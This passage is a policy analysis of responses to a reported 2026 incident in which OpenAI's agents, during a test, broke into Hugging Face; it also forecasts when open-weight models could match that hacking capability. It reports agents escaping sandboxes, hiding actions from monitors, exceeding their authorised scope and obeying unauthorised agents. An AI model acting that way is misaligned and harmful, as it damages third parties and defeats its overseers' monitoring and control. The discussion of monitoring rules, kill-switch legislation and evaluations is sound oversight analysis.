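3. **Do other firms believe that it could have happened to them?** Good evidence would be firms that search their own records or change their own practices without an order to do so.
4. **What does it cost a firm to do nothing?** Statements of concern cost very little. Fines, lost insurance, lost customers and a regulator's power to close a site cost a lot.
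5. **Had someone written the remedy before the incident?** A draft law, a tested standard or an institution to copy can save months.
6. **Who wants to use the incident for something else?** Scholars Strategy Network (2013), in a policy brief by Birkland, argues that real learning is possible even in the rush after a disaster if investigators plan for such diversions.
7. **Can the remedy reach everyone who could cause the next incident?** INPO could cover the whole American industry because nobody could run a commercial reactor without a licence.
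8. **What will people do differently in a year?** A useful answer names a practice that an outsider can check, such as how quickly a firm responds to an alert.

An incident can be useful without good answers to every question. The Morris worm put little pressure on software companies and still led to a response team that other countries copied. But a remedy that costs firms a great deal will probably need good answers to the third, fourth and fifth questions at the same time, and there may be only a few months to get them.

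## What companies and governments did after July 2026

By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Congress had not passed a law on AI agents. Members had proposed at least half a dozen bills, but work on some of them had started before the attack. State officials had opened investigations that OpenAI has to respond to. AI companies had paused some of their work, mostly for days or weeks, and had made promises that nobody can enforce.

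Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked on 22 July whether the incident would finally bring regulation. The answer depends partly on whether a measure is binding, meaning that ignoring it carries a legal penalty. Companies can drop voluntary measures whenever they like, and a bill has no force until it becomes law. The answer also depends on whether the attack caused a measure or merely came before it. Illinois's AI bill SB 315 and a June executive order on vetting models, for example, both predate the attack.

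### Pauses and new rules inside the companies

In the last week of July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington, still pushing for the speedy release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

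OpenAI's two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, for the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. The run was still on hold when the company published its "warning shot" statement on 26 August, but OpenAI later said it had restarted the run on 28 August.

The new monitoring rules may last longer. OpenAI now requires monitors to read the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. For models in the class of Astra, its next flagship, the rule covers all tool use. Automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

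This rule addresses one of the clearest failures of the summer, when staff received an alert about the test on 27 June and let it continue for another week. Under the rule, the activity should stop unless someone can explain the alert. But OpenAI's own staff still make that decision, and the company can change the rule without asking anyone.

OpenAI cited the incident and the capabilities of Astra as separate reasons for tightening its safeguards, so it would probably have made some of these changes without the incident. In direct response to what went wrong in July, OpenAI is also training its agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

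In September another OpenAI research model got limited internet access, this time because of a configuration error. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although the company did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, so it began around 20 September.

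OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI says that it repaired the flaws. It also says that none of the escape routes was both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring, which doesn't mean that agents can't escape.

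Outsiders have checked only part of this work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times they had not verified the fixes. Eleven days is short compared with the weeks or months METR thinks an outside investigation of the causes might take.

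OpenAI has kept searching its records and has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, planned for October, at least for a time, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No regulator required this decision, which may have cost OpenAI more than either pause because a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell.

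Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By then it had found three break-ins by its own models, which it had looked for only after OpenAI's admission. The attack on Hugging Face therefore probably contributed indirectly to Anthropic's pause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most ambitious proposals in an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was on the same theme. Another proposal would give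 developers a shared way to report incidents involving agents, which would make it easier to keep a running list that helps officials notice a trend.

Companies committed to letting evaluators in, which is easier for them than slowing down. A company can let evaluators in without falling behind its rivals, but one that slows down alone may lose customers to those that carry on. The commitment could still be valuable, because an evaluator inside the company might have asked in June why a test was still running after an alert. Whether it works will depend on what evaluators may see and publish, and OpenAI limited both in the July investigation.

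### Investigations under existing law

State officials moved faster than Congress because they could use existing laws. State Attorneys General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) argues that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. But the fifteen attorneys general only asked the company to preserve its records, and the House subcommittee only asked for a briefing.

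On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena that requires OpenAI to respond to his investigation of the hack (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's lawsuit followed in November. A subpoena can force OpenAI to hand over records but not to change how it runs its tests. A court judgment or settlement might force that change, but probably not for some time.

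States were investigating OpenAI before July. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported on 13 June that a coalition of attorneys general was already investigating the company and had asked for information on a wide range of topics. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The Alabama subpoena is plainly about the Hugging Face attack, but the broader investigations would have gone ahead without it.

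The strongest federal action of the summer also came before the attack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

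The government had already used a power designed for exports to force a company to withdraw two hosted models because of possible misuse.

### Washington in September

Congress turned to the subject in earnest in mid-September, after several warnings from the industry. On 15 September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but was unsure whether it would advance. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that day.

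The next day Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to speed up his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) explains that the companies, not the government, would decide when to use the switch. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because he worried that an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only delay action.

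Paul's objection was enough to block the bill because Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, describes this as the latest of Congress's failed attempts to advance AI legislation. The attempt did fail, but one senator's objection is little evidence of how many others would have voted for the bill.

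On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a safety accord. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. They agreed that companies should have internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law backs it. According to the Associated Press, the accord leaves open the possibility of future regulation.

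The following day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Altman had declined an invitation from Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the subcommittee. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. The witnesses included the president of METR and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked in 2020 what a warning shot might look like and now runs the AI Futures Project.

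Hawley wants the law to treat agents as products, so that a company that designs one recklessly pays for the damage, and to make users liable for deploying one recklessly. He also wants to make clear that the criminal laws against hacking apply, which would address Schneier's question about why nobody had charged OpenAI. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that such laws can be hard to use because prosecutors have to prove intent, a standard that Congress wrote with human hackers in mind. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its agents do even if it was careful.

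Strict liability would suit the July attack better than a recklessness rule. A court might take years to decide whether OpenAI was reckless to resume testing on 7 July, but nobody disputes whose agents broke in. Strict liability would work less well against a developer that had little money, or one that had published a model's weights and had no part in how others used them.

Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans talked mainly about staying ahead of China, while the Democrats asked for mandatory safety standards. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut also promoted a 2025 bill he had written with Hawley, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. The bill, as posted on Congress.wiki, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for failing to comply. Because it predates the attack, the attack could at most have given it new publicity.

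### Whether the Kill Switch bill would have covered the July attack

The bill most closely linked to Hugging Face is the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. It would require AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut a system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order them to use that ability after a serious incident.

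The sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) had written the bill before the attack became public, though the attack gave them a better moment to introduce it. The text carries a drafting stamp of 13 July. Hugging Face did not disclose the break-in until 16 July, and nobody outside the two companies could have known of OpenAI's role on the date of the stamp. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that the sponsors also cited an incident of 12 June, apparently the dispute over Anthropic's models.

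This would matter less if the bill suited the attack. It has three main tests of coverage:

1. **Cost.** A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
2. **Company.** A "covered entity" operates such technology, offers it to others through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, and took at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. It must meet all of these conditions.
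3. **Incident.** A "covered incident" includes interference with a shutdown, hiding an action from a monitor, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. In every case, it has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

OpenAI's internal model was similar in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, so it probably meets the cost condition. The revenue condition depends on what "such technology" means. GPT‑5.6 Sol came out in 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, and OpenAI never sold the internal model. If the phrase means one particular model, a company could release a new model every year and never be covered in the year of its release. If it means all of a company's expensive models together, OpenAI easily qualifies. The sponsors seem more likely to have intended the second reading, but they should state it explicitly.

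Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill applies to companies that offer AI systems to third parties, but its definition of the covered technology doesn't include that condition. Once OpenAI is covered because of the products it sells, its duty to keep a working off switch could therefore extend to an expensive internal model as well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only the systems that a company offers to third parties.

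The main obstacle to applying the bill is its exclusion for testing, because the agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI would have a good argument that the whole attack fell outside the law.

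One of the minor early signs might be more likely to count, because the agent that used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May was in a training run, which isn't clearly a form of testing.

DHS could not easily fix this. The bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, but not the definition of covered incidents. DHS could extend coverage to more developers and still have to ignore whatever their models did during tests.

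A switch would not have stopped the attack either, because the agents had left Hugging Face by 13 July and OpenAI did not notice their activity until 19 July. The bill also gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to report it, two weeks after it actually went public.

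A developer of open-weight models with little revenue presents a different problem:

| Test | OpenAI in July | A low-revenue developer of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Computing worth over $100 million | Probably met | Depends on the model |
| Offers the technology through an interface or hosted service | Met by its commercial products | Doubtful if people can only download it |
| At least $500 million in revenue the year before | Met if its models count together | Not met |
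| Incident happens outside structured testing | Probably not met | Would usually be met in a real attack |
| Company could carry out a shutdown order | Yes | Not for copies on other people's computers |

Such a developer would be exempt because its revenue is too low. Covering it would still achieve little, because the developer can't stop a model that runs on somebody else's machine. DHS would have to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions, so it might eventually lower the revenue threshold. A large cloud company that earns enough from hosting an open-weight model could also be covered, and could turn off its own copy, but other copies would keep running.

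Lieu seems to have been thinking mainly of hosted models. In an interview that his office reproduced on 6 August, he said Congress should act this year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Within those limits, the bill is fairly strong. A company that broke the ordinary rules would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company could ask DHS to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. DHS would also check compliance through audits or inspections. Companies' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, though, so the public might never see them.

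The bill has not left the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors up to 19 October, only two of them Republicans. Moran joined on the first day, nobody else joined until 15 September, and nine of the 12 joined in October. The House was away for much of August, which explains some of the delay, but these dates suggest that September's warnings and new incidents won the bill more support than the attack itself did.

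### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would come closer to covering what happened in July. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it to require safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits from frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The inclusion of internal use matters because OpenAI's agents were never a product. But the attack on Hugging Face fell short of a catastrophe, so the emergency power might not have applied. The reporting and audit requirements would probably have been more useful.

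The law firm Crowell & Moring dates the FRONTIER Act to June, but that is probably the date of the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The House numbers its bills in order, and the FRONTIER Act has a higher number than the Kill Switch bill of 23 July. Either way, the FRONTIER Act's main ideas predate the attack.

The sponsors disagree about how far the bill should override state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. Supporters of this provision want one national rule. Critics fear that a weak federal law would wipe out stronger state laws, which is a serious concern because only state laws have made much progress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only the weaker state laws. It would also require companies to disclose more about AI systems that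 help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan may proceed without him.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, focuses on defending networks against AI agents. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), it would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and cutting off agents on an organisation's network. Gottheimer compares this to giving every agent a driving licence.

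Standards like these could help a hospital that doesn't know which agents its suppliers have installed. They would be less help to a company in Hugging Face's position, because an agent that breaks in with someone else's credentials won't identify itself. But better monitoring works against any intruder, including one running on a downloaded model whose developer is beyond the reach of American law. This bill depends less on the developer's cooperation than any of the others.

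The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). The House and Senate versions of the Sanders-Casar bill are in committee.

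### The November elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with majorities from January of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took six governorships from the Republicans and won the attorney general's office in five more states, which could lead to more lawsuits like California's.

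AI clearly mattered to voters, but it's less clear which part of it concerned them. In one exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. A voter who objects to a noisy data centre and a higher electricity bill may have no opinion about agents that escape from tests. Voters also approved local measures to restrict data centres (more than 40 by Crowell & Moring's count, about 33 by the count Landes cites), none of which concerned the safety of frontier models.

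A September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Since the survey came after a summer of incidents and warnings, it can't show how much opinion moved because of the Hugging Face incident.

The new majority has promised investigations, including into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but has not agreed on who will run them. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer kept his place as leader of the Senate Democrats against a challenger who had supported a joint committee on AI.

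More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system fails, the caucus plans to find out quickly why and advise Congress on how to respond. It has no legal powers, but in the next incident its members could start asking questions before the company involved publishes a report.

Chip exports have also taken up much of Congress's attention. Both parties pressed for tighter controls in the annual defence bill, which has to pass and so offers a quicker route than any of the AI safety bills. In December, senators worried about AI were at least as likely to be talking about chips as about agents.

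Lieu still hopes for a vote on the Kill Switch bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If he doesn't get one, he will be better placed to press for the bill in the next Congress, because House Democrats made him their caucus chair in November.

### What the attack changed

The table lists the main responses. "Indirect" means that the attack probably contributed to the response through a later event, such as another company's search of its records.

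| Response | Force | Status in early December | Link to the July attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Voluntary | Over | Direct, though Astra was also a reason |
| OpenAI's monitoring rules | Voluntary | Announced in August | Direct, though Astra was also a reason |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Voluntary | Ended on 1 October | A later incident caused it |
| Shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra | Voluntary | October release dropped | Later tests caused it |
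| Anthropic's pauses | Voluntary | Planned for several weeks | Indirect |
| Evaluators inside companies | Voluntary | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them | Indirect |
| Shared incident reporting | Proposed | No binding duty | Indirect |
| Alabama subpoena | Binding | Issued on 24 August | Direct |
| California lawsuit | Binding if the state wins | No ruling | Direct |
| FTC inquiry | Uses existing legal powers | Open when the FTC confirmed it | Already under way |
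| White House Accord | Voluntary | Signed on 29 September | Indirect |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | In a House committee | Drafted before, introduced after |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Trahan is rewriting it | Grew out of a June draft |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | Not law | Probably indirect |

Foreign governments also acted, but their actions are less closely connected to the events of July. The European Union, which already had an AI law, requested information. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The channel could be useful if one country's agents broke into the other's systems. But the summit had much wider purposes, and diplomats might have agreed on an AI dialogue anyway.

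Without the attack, Congress would still have had the Kill Switch bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing plan and something like the FRONTIER Act. State attorneys general and the FTC would still have been investigating AI companies. Democrats would probably still have won the elections, and voters would still have disliked data centres.

The attack's most obvious effects were inside the companies. OpenAI stopped profitable work and rewrote its monitoring rules within six weeks of its admission. Anthropic searched its records, found break-ins it had missed and paused some of its tests. Anthropic's response is good evidence that other firms believed a similar attack could have happened to them. Altman's change from pressing for a quick release in July to endorsing a slower pace in September also suggests that the attack had an effect, though Astra's abilities and the later incidents may have influenced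 him as much.

For legislators, the attack on Hugging Face mostly made existing ideas more urgent. It also shifted the argument from what people might do with AI to what agents might do by themselves, and without that shift Hawley would have had little reason to hold a hearing on rogue agents. The effect lasted longer than that of the Chinese state hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which faded within a month. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were still warning the White House task force on superintelligence that cyber threats were outpacing the country's defences. But new incidents kept happening, so it is impossible to say how long the attack alone would have held anyone's attention.

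Any federal rule that a company could be punished for breaking remained blocked. Slowness and division in Congress do not fully explain this, because on 1 December it sent Trump a bill to speed up permits for energy projects. That bill had skipped the usual hearings, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). AI companies wanted it because data centres need power. The safety bills had no comparable backing, and their supporters had not agreed on a single version. In Kingdon's terms, Congress recognised the problem but had too many competing policies, and the politics were still against all of them.

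The elections changed some of this, but Trump remains president and could veto a safety law in 2027. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, which would take four Republicans. Hawley, Kennedy and a few others have shown interest, so four seems possible. Eleven would probably require either a much worse incident or a bill that Trump was willing to sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats build on the legislative framework that the White House published in March, but its priorities were matters such as child safety, electricity prices and intellectual property, not agents that break into other companies.

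## How soon open-weight models reach the same offensive capability

None of the bills before Congress could switch off a model that people have already downloaded, so it matters how soon such a model could do what OpenAI's agents did in July. OpenAI predicted that open-source models would "soon reach comparable capabilities" but gave no date. In hacking tests in July and October 2026, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose weights are kept private. If that gap holds, an open-weight model would match the July agents' test scores between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027, and the October results suggest the later part of that period. However, the tests leave out much of what made the attack possible.

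### How to measure the lag

The *open-weight lag* is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and its appearing in an open-weight one. To measure it, an evaluator tests an open-weight model, finds the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counts the months between their releases:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to score at least as high

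*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a page on a personal website, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks into one score. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not indicate how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

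The formula covers only levels that open-weight models have already reached, but OpenAI was predicting when they would reach a new one. Using a measured lag as a forecast assumes that open-weight developers will take as long to make the next improvement as they took to make the last.

Release dates also depend on company decisions. If a developer holds back a finished closed model for three months of safety tests, the measured lag shrinks by three months, even though nobody has become better at building models.

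### Why general and cyber tests disagree

An open-weight model can lag closed models by less in hacking than in overall ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2. At hacking, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older than GLM-5.2.

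The answer depends on what the test includes. The table shows some of CAISI's reported scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that escaped its test environment in the spring.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Solve school competition maths | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
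| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both get nearly everything right on maths and science tests, so their scores there barely differ. An index that weights those tests heavily will make GLM-5.2 look close to the frontier, even though Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

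A model can also score misleadingly high on a public test if it saw the problems, or similar ones, during training. GLM-5.2 was 14 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 38 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. PortBench may simply be harder. However, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

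Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lag less in general capability than in hacking, the reverse of CAISI's result. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models since January had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking, found in October. The two figures cover different models and different months, so the type of test may explain only part of the difference. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

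The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests one reason why a model's hacking ability might lag behind its general ability. Some developers may train their models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude would be trained on few examples of hacking. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, of distilling an Anthropic model.

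This explanation may be right about Kimi K3, but it relies partly on an unproven accusation. It also doesn't fit GLM-5.2 well, because in CAISI's tests that model was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

### What AISI measured in July

The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it thought might be the leading open-weight models when they were released.

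The first part of the test had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst with little security knowledge could manage the easiest, while the eight hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the leading models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

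The second part was closer to a real attack. In "The Last Ones", an agent must get through a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the leading models at hacking even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged by at least seven months on this test, so the headline range mainly describes GLM-5.2. That range is a reasonable estimate of when the *first* open-weight model catches up, but an attacker who picks a weaker one will be further behind.

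AISI considers the network simulation weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer simulations than tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated network had nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI did not tune its set-up to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned against applying the results to abilities other than hacking.

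The cyber lag may have shortened since early 2025, but these figures don't show that it is still shortening. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. That range overlaps with the July range, which is based on only two models. Epoch's October result falls within both. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported an estimate of five to seven months from AISI's Andrew Strait. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

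### What later tests found

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the best American models. The two institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full strength. The Decoder reports the American models' average score on ExploitBench.

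| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, but also clearly trailed the frontier models. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. They did not use the scores to estimate how many months it is behind the frontier.

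Irregular, the company that had supplied Anthropic's test environment, reached a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failures better than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before. On Irregular's hardest set of tasks, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

By October, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber rankings. Epoch rated it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On 29 October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks against six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

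The Firefox result suggests that open-weight models had improved somewhat since July, when Kimi K3 could not get its own code to run in any ExploitBench task. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different browser software and probably different budgets. GLM-5.3 also started from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, which indicated where to look for flaws. By contrast, several of the flaws that OpenAI's agents used in July were previously unknown.

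### Projecting forward from July

Adding the measured lags to mid-July 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face took place, gives these dates:

| Measurement | Lag | When an open-weight model would catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general ability, May 2026 | About 4 months | Mid-November 2026 |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Mid-November 2026 to mid-February 2027 |
| Epoch, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mid-January to mid-February 2027 |
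| AISI, hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Mid-January to mid-May 2027 |

The first row deserves the least weight because it does not measure hacking. AISI's July estimate implies that the period had begun by early December, while both estimates in the last two rows imply that it had not.

Mid-July is also a rough starting point. Evaluators measure the lag from one public release to another, but the internal model that did most of the work in the attack was never publicly released. If OpenAI had prepared a similar model for sale, it might have come out months later, and the projected dates would be later by the same amount. OpenAI was already selling GPT‑5.6 Sol before the attack, so the projected dates for matching that model should be earlier.

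The projection also assumes that leading open-weight developers keep publishing their best weights. If they stop, the lag could grow even while their private models improve. One developer that keeps publishing is enough to prevent this, because the lag is measured using the best open-weight model from any developer.

The weakest assumption is that the lag will stay the same after a sudden improvement. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Both models appeared in April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November.

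Epoch's result, published on 16 October, gives a partial check. Six to seven months earlier was mid-March to mid-April, but GLM-5.3 was already out when the result was published, so the level it matched is probably a little older still. That would be about the level of the frontier just before the April jump. Four months was therefore probably too short for open-weight models to match Mythos Preview, and the models that attacked Hugging Face came later. On this evidence, a match by mid-November seems unlikely, but one in the first half of 2027 is quite plausible.

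"Soon" is a fair word for any of these dates if the person using it is planning a law or rebuilding a company's defences.

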